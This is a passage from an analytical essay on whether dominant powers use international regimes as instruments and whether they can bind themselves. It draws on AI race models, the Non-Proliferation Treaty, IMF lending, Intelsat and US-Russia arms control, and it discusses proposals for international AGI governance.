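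Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses the technology while one is behind if the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version at once. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to use a dangerous technology that they would otherwise have left unused. They found that lower enmity never raised the risk, and they warn against concluding that outsiders should widen or narrow the gap between great powers, since reducing hostility may work better.

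A leader might also trade part of its lead for the other side's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological dominance is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two states falls within certain sizes.

### Newer models and the historical record

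Models from 2025 and 2026 also differ on whether a bigger catastrophe makes rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner gains a large advantage, rivals may race however terrible the shared disaster would be. This could happen, for example, if each side is sure that the other will deploy a dangerous system anyway. Both then face the same disaster whoever goes first, so only the prize affects their choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

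*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they can keep to a safe pace but cannot race in equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

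The condition for mutual restraint to pay is fairly simple when the yearly risk λ is constant. Let *m* be the yearly growth in each firm's profits if both develop at full speed, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Two firms that start level, at the edge of what is safe, do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × *m*.

If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is a 5 per cent yearly risk of disaster. The threshold doesn't depend on the discount rate, so patient and impatient firms make the same comparison, although patience makes restraint easier to sustain. The leader in this model may also stop on its own. It develops up to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

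As in Fearon's model, restraint is harder when cheating takes longer to detect, and here firms can delay detection by hiding what they have built. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, supports this. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each thinks the other may be a firm that never stops. This is compatible with the result from Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing that a rival is close behind encourages haste, because Fudenberg and Koh consider knowledge that the rival has stopped, which makes stopping safer. An inspection system would probably reveal both kinds of information.

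None of these models can show how dangerous a real race is, because their results depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as enmity and the yearly chance of disaster. They also assume that the players agree about the risk, but governments often disagree about it. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, and only suggest that their results might extend to the United States and China. Experts also disagree about whether speed is bad. In the collection on general AI, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety.

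In practice, leaders have not always used their lead to be careful. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 physicists on the American bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The calculation behind the fear was wrong, but some concern remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test, and no other country was close to building a bomb.

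In the 1950s the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. But President Eisenhower still gave American commanders in Europe authority to use them if the Soviets invaded, knowing that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". He wanted to be sure of stopping the Soviet army, which was much larger than the Western forces facing it. Eisenhower accepted some risk that his nuclear lead might have let him avoid, in order to make up for a weakness in conventional forces. The models leave out this kind of tradeoff because they treat a race as a contest in one technology.

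## Regimes used as instruments, and the test of nuclear non-proliferation

A leading power that refuses to give up its advantage may still want international rules, since some rules hold its rivals back and require little of it. A regime becomes an instrument when the power uses its rules to pursue interests separate from the regime's stated purpose. Such a regime may still serve that purpose and make people safer.

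A dominant power can use a regime as an instrument in three ways. It can write rules that favour it, such as a ban on a weapon that exempts the countries that already have one. It can apply the rules selectively, punishing an enemy for something it lets a friend do. Or it can abandon a rule, or obtain an exemption, once the rule gets in its way.

A biased rule may reduce the danger if everyone obeys it, even though the burden is unfair. If the leading power doesn't enforce a rule against its friends, the danger they pose doesn't fall. Abandoning a rule can weaken those that remain, because other states see that the leading power keeps its commitments only while they suit it.

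### Power and the choice of rules

In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), the American realist John Mearsheimer described institutions as "basically a reflection of the distribution of power in the world". He argued that great powers create institutions out of self-interest and that these institutions have no independent effect on what states do. In his view, the balance of power between the superpowers kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO merely reflected that balance. Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in 1995 that governments would hardly spend so much money and effort on institutions that changed nothing.

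One of Mearsheimer's two claims can be true without the other. A rule may exist only because a strong state wanted it and still change what weaker states do, which is often why the strong state wanted it.

In *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991), Krasner set out his milder view, that power decides which common rule states adopt. An agreement is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Several agreements can meet this test. For example, standard A for a new technology might give the leader 8 and its partners 3, while standard B gives the leader 3 and its partners 8. With no common standard, nobody gains anything. If the leader adopts A and refuses to switch, its partners do best to adopt it too.

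Krasner found that strong states did as they pleased in radio broadcasting and satellite observation, where states disagreed about principles and power was very unequal. But states did create regimes for radio frequencies, where countries could interfere with one another's signals and strong states needed weak ones to cooperate.

If the technology is dangerous, the leader may use its power to select the less safe agreement. Suppose that standard A cuts the danger by a fifth and standard B cuts it by three fifths. The leader will choose A if the extra 5 it gains from A is worth more to it than the extra safety from B.

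In Krasner's account, weaker states at least gain from cooperating. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that some members of a regime would have preferred that it never existed. A group of states has "go-it-alone power" if it can proceed without the others and leave them worse off than before. Suppose a country's payoff is 5 before a trade bloc forms, but afterwards is 3 if it joins and 2 if it stays out. It joins voluntarily and still ends up worse off than before. In Gruber's account, Mexico's leaders sought free trade with the United States largely because Canada had already secured it in 1988. Wide membership therefore does not prove that a regime benefits all its members.

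In a 1982 essay published alongside Krasner's definition of a regime, Susan Strange called regime analysis value-biased because it assumed that everyone wanted more order of the existing kind. Many American scholars were asking how to preserve arrangements that the United States had made. Strange wanted them to ask which values those arrangements served, and who gained and lost from the bargains behind them. Her criticism can still apply to a regime meant to prevent a catastrophe. Almost everyone wants to prevent one, but the leading state can influence which danger the rules address, and may treat other countries' weapons as the problem and its own as part of the solution.

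### Informal control of the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies, and it can suspend a loan if they don't. The United States has roughly 17 per cent of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions, which need 85 per cent, but it needs other members' support to win an ordinary vote on a loan.

The political scientist Randall Stone tested whether powerful countries influence the IMF in ways that votes do not show. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), he used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study whether the IMF was more lenient when governments with powerful friends broke their loan promises. He measured a country's influence by the American aid it received, its membership in post-colonial organisations and how it voted at the United Nations.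 The IMF enforced its loans less strictly for countries with more influence. Because the measures also cover ties to former colonial powers, the United States was probably not the only patron protecting its clients.

Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) offers an explanation. The leader leaves ordinary business to the formal rules but intervenes informally when something important to it is at stake. Other members tolerate this because the leader might otherwise ignore the institution altogether. Suppose a leader gains 10 from the institution in each of nine ordinary years, but would lose 150 by following a rule in the tenth. Following the rule would leave it with a net loss of 60, so it would be better off outside the institution. If it can set the rule aside that year, it gains 90 over the decade. Other members that each gain 8 in an ordinary year and lose 20 when the leader intervenes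 still gain 52 overall.

Exceptions for friendly states weaken a lending regime's credibility, since a borrower that expects its patron to protect it has less reason to reform. In lending, the damage is usually limited to wasted money and delayed reform. But a leading power that overlooks a friendly state's nuclear weapons programme may leave the world with another nuclear arsenal for generations.

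### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members. It favours the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These countries can keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, but they must not help others to get them. All other members promise never to acquire any.

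In return, the members without nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI of the treaty, that all members will "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. But the non-nuclear members' own duties took effect at once and inspectors can check them, while the duty to negotiate has no deadline, inspectors or penalty.

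The inspections, which diplomats call safeguards, work partly like an audit. Each non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the records with measurements. For a given site and period, the missing material is

*M* = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A site that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 90 and ends with 521 has 9 kilograms unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the site would have to explain the gap. At a plant that handles 5,000 kilograms a year, a measuring error of 1 per cent is 50 kilograms, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

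An audit cannot find material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it. The treaty does not require its five nuclear powers to open their weapons plants to inspection.

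The United States did give something up for the treaty. In the early 1960s it had planned a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO allies, including West Germany, would help crew and control. The Soviets strongly objected, and Washington dropped the plan before the treaty was finished. It still kept American nuclear bombs at bases in allied countries, arguing that the treaty allowed this.

### How the United States won members

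In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a combination of a cartel and a grand bargain. The superpowers had seen new nuclear arsenals disrupt relations within their alliances, so they worked together to coerce countries that held out. Because they did not have the resources to coerce every country, the bargain had to be good enough for the rest to comply willingly. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply.

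Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* begins instead with local rivalries. Many pairs of neighbours face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each wants the bomb if the other might get it. A common treaty sets the terms for everyone, while the superpowers use private threats and bribes to influence individual countries.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) gives the United States the leading role in the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Gibbons argues that the effort Washington needed to get a country to join depended on how closely that country was tied to the American-led order. Close partners usually joined after ordinary diplomacy. Countries with weaker ties needed more, such as aid or a personal appeal from the president. Adversaries faced coercion, which often failed. Her cases include Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, South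 Africa and Cuba. Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) discuss the book at length in *Roundtable Review 15-35*.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller doubts that coercion was as rare as Gibbons claims. The United States and Canada hinted that Japan might lose nuclear supplies if it did not ratify the treaty, and Washington also threatened Egypt and South Africa. Even a friendly appeal from an American president could imply that refusing would harm relations. Another reviewer, Michal Onderco, thinks that Gibbons understates how much European allies helped, and notes that her evidence comes mostly from American archives. Those records show more about what Washington wanted than about why other governments agreed.

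The biggest test came in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and members had to decide how long to extend it. Indonesia and other non-aligned countries wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a full ban on nuclear tests and to take disarmament more seriously. Extending the treaty for short periods would have let them demand progress at each renewal. The United States persuaded South Africa not to support Indonesia's demands, and members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. According to Gibbons, the non-nuclear countries got no legally binding commitments in exchange.

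The non-nuclear countries did get political promises, including one to complete a test ban by 1996. Negotiators finished the treaty on time and the United States signed it, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. By then, the non-nuclear countries had given up their best opportunity to bargain.

### Did the treaty and sanctions slow the spread?

Few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have tried to build nuclear weapons, but many may never have wanted any. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 20 want the bomb. The other 80 all join the treaty, and so do ten of the 20. Five of those ten members then try to build the bomb, and so do five of the ten nonmembers. The share that tries is about 6 per cent among the 90 members and 50 per cent among the nonmembers, so the treaty looks very effective even though it has changed no country's behaviour.

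CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this problem is hard to solve. Governments choose whether to join the treaty, and those that want a bomb have strong reasons to hide it. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few cases that reclassifying one or two can change a result. Of the 13 statistical studies CSIS lists, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

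In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that countries choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify it in a given year, then compared members with otherwise similar nonmembers. The yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for nonmembers and 1.14 per cent for members, about a sixth as high.

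A country's hidden wish for the bomb could still affect both whether it joined the treaty and how it behaved later. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that this wish would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding, but a weaker one could still make the treaty's effect look larger than it was. Their study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty worked, but it cannot settle the question.

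The treaty may also restrain a country after its government changes. If a government with no interest in the bomb joins and its successor wants one years later, the new leaders can withdraw, but expelling inspectors would reveal their plans to countries that might impose sanctions or attack. One government's decision can therefore make a dangerous choice harder for later governments, which matters when the danger is long-run.

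According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, North Korea is the only country that has withdrawn from the treaty, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. But North Korea had separated some plutonium before it announced its final withdrawal in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

American sanctions may have worked by deterring countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that they have had this effect since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, but that they did not stop programmes already under way. Countries that depend heavily on the United States are likely to give up the idea before it imposes sanctions. Those that go ahead tend to be the ones that can withstand sanctions, so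 the policy looks like a failure when judged only by the countries sanctioned.

The treaty's effects are hard to separate from those of American power. Inspections make a secret programme easier to detect, and the threat of sanctions gives governments a reason to fear detection. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime as a whole has substantially reduced proliferation.

The number of nuclear-armed countries does not settle the matter either. It was five when states signed the treaty and is nine now. In the 2024 roundtable, Tom Sauer argues that the regime has failed if every additional nuclear state is a problem. Gibbons replies that many people had expected far more. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than 30 have at least explored acquiring them. Sauer is right that a prediction is not evidence of what would have happened.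 But by his standard, a regime would be a failure even if it had prevented most of the spread.

### Enforcement and American priorities

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help and resumed aid. It cut off most aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its programme, also sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

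Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, so neither broke a promise under it. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. Around 1969 the United States stopped pressing Israel to join, and other countries in the Middle East have objected ever since that Washington treats an Israeli arsenal very differently from a possible Arab or Iranian one.

Kaplow (2015) offers an explanation that depends less on favouritism. Punishing a violator is burdensome, so governments consider whether it is likely to work. They infer what the violator wants from the related agreements it has joined. They might treat two countries that break the same rule differently because one seems more likely to return to compliance. This could explain some differences in enforcement, but American policy towards Pakistan followed the war in Afghanistan too closely for it to be the whole explanation.

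It is unclear how much such exceptions harmed the wider regime. Gibbons argues that the regime weakens when a president puts other goals first, as Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan did. Miller agrees that both were less committed to non-proliferation but sees no clear evidence that the regime weakened under them. Reagan's tolerance of Pakistan's nuclear program did damage, since Pakistan got the bomb, but nobody has shown that it changed how other countries treated the treaty.

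A leader can also use a safety rule to justify force. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, claiming that it had illegal weapons programmes. UN inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and searches after the invasion found no active one. In his introduction to the roundtable on Gibbons's book, Campbell Craig writes that the non-proliferation regime let officials in Washington and London present a war they already wanted as an international good. In her review of the book, S.M. Amadae cites John Mueller's estimate that the war led to hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, and objects that Gibbons never shows that the regime justifies such harm.

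### India and the suppliers' rule

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States responded by bringing the main exporters of nuclear technology together in what is now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed that countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers could buy reactors and fuel only if they opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not meet this condition.

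President George W. Bush wanted an exemption for India. His officials saw the country, a democracy with a growing economy, as a partner that could balance China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. In 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan under which India would separate its civilian and military nuclear sites, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt on testing. The suppliers decide by consensus, and a few small members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted. They gave way on 6 September 2008 after heavy American pressure.

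Supporters argued that India would never disarm in order to buy reactors, so it was better to open more of its sites to inspection. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal.

Critics pointed out that imported fuel could help India make weapons even if none of it left the civilian reactors. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 250, leaving 50 for weapons. If it imports 200 tonnes for the power stations, it can use up to 250 tonnes of its own for weapons, and inspectors at the power stations would find nothing wrong.

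The deal also weakened the original bargain, since India got a benefit of membership without giving up the bomb. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, despite American objections that the sales broke the suppliers' rules. But the exemption has not led non-nuclear members to leave the treaty. The United States had pushed for the suppliers' rule and then used its influence to create an exception when the rule stood in the way of a partnership it wanted.

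### The disarmament promise and the 2026 review

The nuclear powers have not disarmed. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives the total for January 2025 as 12,241, with 90 per cent held by the United States and Russia. Most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, not from pressure by non-nuclear members. Some countries are now enlarging their stockpiles.

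In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty to negotiate includes a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Many non-nuclear countries eventually pursued a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

It is uncertain whether the broken promise will cause countries to leave the regime. Gibbons found that disarmament efforts had little influence on earlier decisions to join, yet she recommends more disarmament now. Sauer calls this contradictory, and Miller sees no clear reason why disarmament should matter more in future than it did in the past. Gibbons answers that it mattered little because the United States could persuade or pressure countries one at a time. If American power declines, more countries may act on their resentment. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that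 American non-proliferation policy is already becoming less effective because of a less favourable balance of power, political polarisation at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years, normally by consensus, so a single country can block an agreed outcome. The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April with Do Hung Viet of Vietnam as president. An early draft he circulated brought members "remarkably close" to agreement, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, but the conference ended on 22 May without one. It was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

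The main dispute concerned Iran, a treaty member. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. The next day Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined the attacks. At the 2026 talks, the first draft mentioned Iran's "non-compliance". The last version said only that Iran must "never" develop nuclear weapons, and that wording stayed in brackets because members disagreed. *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the talks apparently failed because the United States insisted on referring to Iran's programme.

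The draft had also lost much of its content on disarmament and proliferation. Negotiators removed concerns about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five recognised nuclear powers' resistance to serious talk of disarmament.

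Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a narrower problem, which is that each of the three failed conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. He thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected plans for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. Avoiding regional disputes might have produced an agreed text, but the 2026 draft was already so weak that adopting it would have changed little.

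The treaty remains in force without a review document, and inspections continue under separate agreements. But Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) found that countries still strongly supported the treaty in words but did little to follow through. If several non-nuclear members left the regime or restricted inspections, that would be a better sign that it was collapsing.

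### New arsenals and existing ones

The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a regime can serve the interests of the country leading it and still make a catastrophe less likely. The treaty preserves an American military advantage, and it has probably kept several countries from getting nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear-armed countries make 36 possible pairs of opponents, while twenty would make 190. Most pairs have no quarrel, but every new arsenal raises the risk of war, theft and accidents.

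Some scholars doubt that fewer nuclear states means less danger. Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, so their spread could bring stability. Scott Sagan, by contrast, has stressed the risk of accidents in the organisations that handle the weapons. Waltz's argument depends on every new nuclear state keeping control of its arsenal and avoiding fatal mistakes for as long as it has the weapons, which is a great deal to expect over many decades.

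A fairer treaty might have lowered the danger further, but it was probably not possible in 1968. Neither superpower was ready to disarm, so the likely alternative to a biased treaty was no treaty. By 1995 the United States faced no comparable rival, and the non-nuclear countries had something to bargain with. The United States still avoided binding commitments, which is harder to excuse as necessary for having a regime at all.

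The treaty did little about the arsenals that could do the most harm. Shulman and Thornley cite forecasts whose yearly rate implies about a 17 per cent chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia over fifty years. Keeping nuclear weapons from other countries does not directly reduce that risk. Amadae suggests that American policy may even add to the danger, because the treaty limits possible opponents while the United States keeps forces designed for fighting a nuclear war. Gibbons replies that non-proliferation is compatible with several nuclear strategies, including purely defensive ones. If she is right, the treaty neither requires the United States to threaten first use of nuclear weapons nor prevents it from doing so.

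## Whether a dominant power can bind itself

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the United States largely free to decide what to do with its own arsenal. A dominant power might sometimes gain by giving up such freedom. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied the settlements that followed major wars and argued that the winners have increasingly accepted limits on themselves to make their preferred order last.

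### Why a leader might accept limits

A major war can leave one state suddenly much stronger than the rest. According to Ikenberry, that state can use its strength to win every dispute, it can withdraw, or it can build institutions that other states will accept. The other states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. If the leader's institutions seem to protect them from both, they may join an order that favours the leader and stay in it for a long time. Ikenberry writes that such institutions "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution limits what a party can do after it wins an election.

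Because the leader trades short-term gains for later ones, the bargain is worth most if it expects its lead to shrink. Suppose that it can take 10 a year by dominating others while its lead lasts and 2 a year afterwards, whereas institutions would give it 7 a year throughout. It gives up 3 a year now to gain 5 a year later. If the lead will last *T* more years and the leader's discount rate is *r*, accepting the limits pays when

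1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ > 3/8.

A leader with 15 years of its lead left gains from accepting the limits at any discount rate below about 6.8 per cent. With 50 years left, that threshold falls to just under 2 per cent. A leader that expects to stay ahead forever has no reason to accept the limits.

The weaker states could also wait, since a declining leader may have to offer better terms later, but Ikenberry thinks a very large gap in power makes them want protection at once. He also argues that democracies make more believable promises, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions and try to influence those decisions. In 1815 Britain's plans for binding institutions failed partly because Tsar Alexander ran Russian policy in a personal and erratic way. After 1945 the United States and its democratic allies built far more institutions, including the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions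 and NATO. Relations among these countries stayed stable even after the Soviet threat ended, which Ikenberry counts as evidence for his theory.

That evidence covered only about ten years, when the United States had no serious rival and little reason to leave. Circumstances may also explain some of what Ikenberry attributes to institutions. *Pushing Restraint*, a review of the book in The National Interest, points out that American military power dissolved almost overnight in 1919, when the peace talks had hardly begun. Ikenberry himself writes that after 1945 the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible.

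### A promise that a strong state can break

A state that is strong enough to build a regime can usually leave it too. Schweller (2001) praised much of Ikenberry's book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* but doubted that institutions really limit a hegemon's power.

In the example, a government that discounts at 2 per cent accepts the limits with 15 years of its lead left. If a new government that discounts at 10 per cent soon takes over, it would gain about 11 in present value by returning to domination. The limits will hold only if it would lose more than that by abandoning them. Regimes have used several devices to increase that loss.

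The leader's voting share can fall as other members use the regime more. The leader then gradually loses control and cannot regain it under the rules without the other members' consent. But votes limit only what the leader does inside the organisation.

Inspecting a dominant power can show that it has broken a promise, but cannot stop it from doing so. In 1967 the United States offered to open its civilian nuclear sites to IAEA inspection but excluded sites directly important to national security, so the inspections reveal little about its weapons.

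When a dominant power and a rival agree to limit themselves reciprocally, the rival can punish a breach by dropping its own limits. Such agreements work best when each side cares more about the other's restraint than about its own freedom.

Domestic law can let a legislature or court stop a government from leaving a treaty, but American law mostly does not. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, but the Constitution does not specify who can end one, and presidents have done so alone. When members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to settle the question. A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without Congress's consent, but most treaties have no such protection.

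### Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but in 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to work on it with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government made this commitment without consulting its allies or having a serious plan for how the project would work. It wanted to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that would mainly serve rich countries.

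The founding agreement of 1964 gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the investment. Negotiators based these shares on estimates of international telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gives the United States 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent.

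The United States could block any decision, but on fourteen matters, including the choice of satellites and the budget, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members to act. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so it also needed some European support. On certain urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after sixty days. A united Europe could therefore delay those decisions but not stop them if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States.

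Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans accepted the terms because they were temporary and the United States had promised to negotiate new ones. The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for the permanent rules, which took effect only in February 1973. The permanent rules moved management of the system from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979 and capped the American voting share.

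| | American share |
|---|---|
| At the start, 1964 | 61% |
| Lowest possible under the 1964 rules | 50.6% |
| Highest possible under the 1973 rules | 40% |
| Actual share of investment in 1996 | 19% |

The 1996 figure comes from *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Comsat was still the largest investor among 139 members. Its share could also rise with use. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports an increase of about two points in one year.

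Intelsat reversed Ikenberry's bargain in one respect, because the United States gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. It used that control to choose satellites in high orbits, where they would stay above one point on the Earth. Poor countries could use these with simple ground stations, whereas the lower satellites AT&T had been working on needed more expensive stations. The leader of a regime for a dangerous technology might likewise care most about the first few decisions, because later members would find them hard to reverse.

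The voting rules gave other countries real influence, but they did not hold the United States to the project. The 1964 agreement let any member leave on three months' notice. When American interests changed, Washington pursued them without leaving. In 1984 it authorised private companies to compete with Intelsat, and in 1996 it proposed splitting the organisation and moving about half of it into a private company. Developing countries resisted most, because they feared losing affordable service. Fibre-optic cables had also taken much of Intelsat's telephone traffic, and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the original American motive. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

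### A proposal to copy Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The United States would start the project with a few allies and initially hold most of the votes, but would need some allied support for important decisions. Interim rules would let the project begin quickly. Forethought claims that this design is unusually feasible, but does not claim that such a project is desirable.

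AI has far more military value than communications satellites had, and private companies lead its development. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes machines essential for producing them. Allies could therefore impose a heavier penalty on an American government that broke the agreement.

That leverage might disappear if the project succeeded. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement after one member had gained a decisive advantage. It also points out that the United States would be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expected its dominance to grow. Early Intelsat worked partly because everyone expected US dominance to decline.

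Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project with a monopoly on developing AGI, designed to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers to let companies with shareholders from many countries build AGI. He thinks this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI arrives soon. But the host government could still seize a company or rewrite the law, so his plan includes measures to reduce the risk of expropriation.

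### Arms control between the United States and Russia

Nuclear arms control is a test of whether dominant powers can bind themselves where the danger is greatest. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles and missile defences. Later treaties required deep cuts. In 1990 each side had about 10,000 strategic warheads, which are designed to reach the other's homeland. According to the Kyiv Independent, the main limits of New START, which took effect in 2011, were 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side.

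The United States also accepted intrusive inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, including 846 American missiles. For thirteen years, Soviet and then Russian inspectors monitored a missile plant in Utah, while Americans monitored one in Votkinsk. The United States later refused visits to its biological laboratories, but under the INF Treaty its rival had offered equal access to something the United States badly wanted to see.

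These limits lasted only while both sides wanted them. In 2002 President George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty on missile defences after giving six months' notice. Russia, then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, responded by abandoning START II, another arms treaty, but that treaty had never taken effect, so the United States lost little. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also worried about China, which had many missiles of this type and had never joined the treaty. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Even destroying its missiles had not made the limit very hard for the United States to reverse, because it still knew how to build them.

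A third power can weaken reciprocal limits even if neither member cheats. Suppose the United States would gain 4 units of benefit against Russia by exceeding a limit but lose 6 from Russia's matching build-up, so it keeps to the limit. If the extra weapons would also be worth 3 units against China, the total gain rises to 7, which exceeds the loss, and the United States leaves the agreement.

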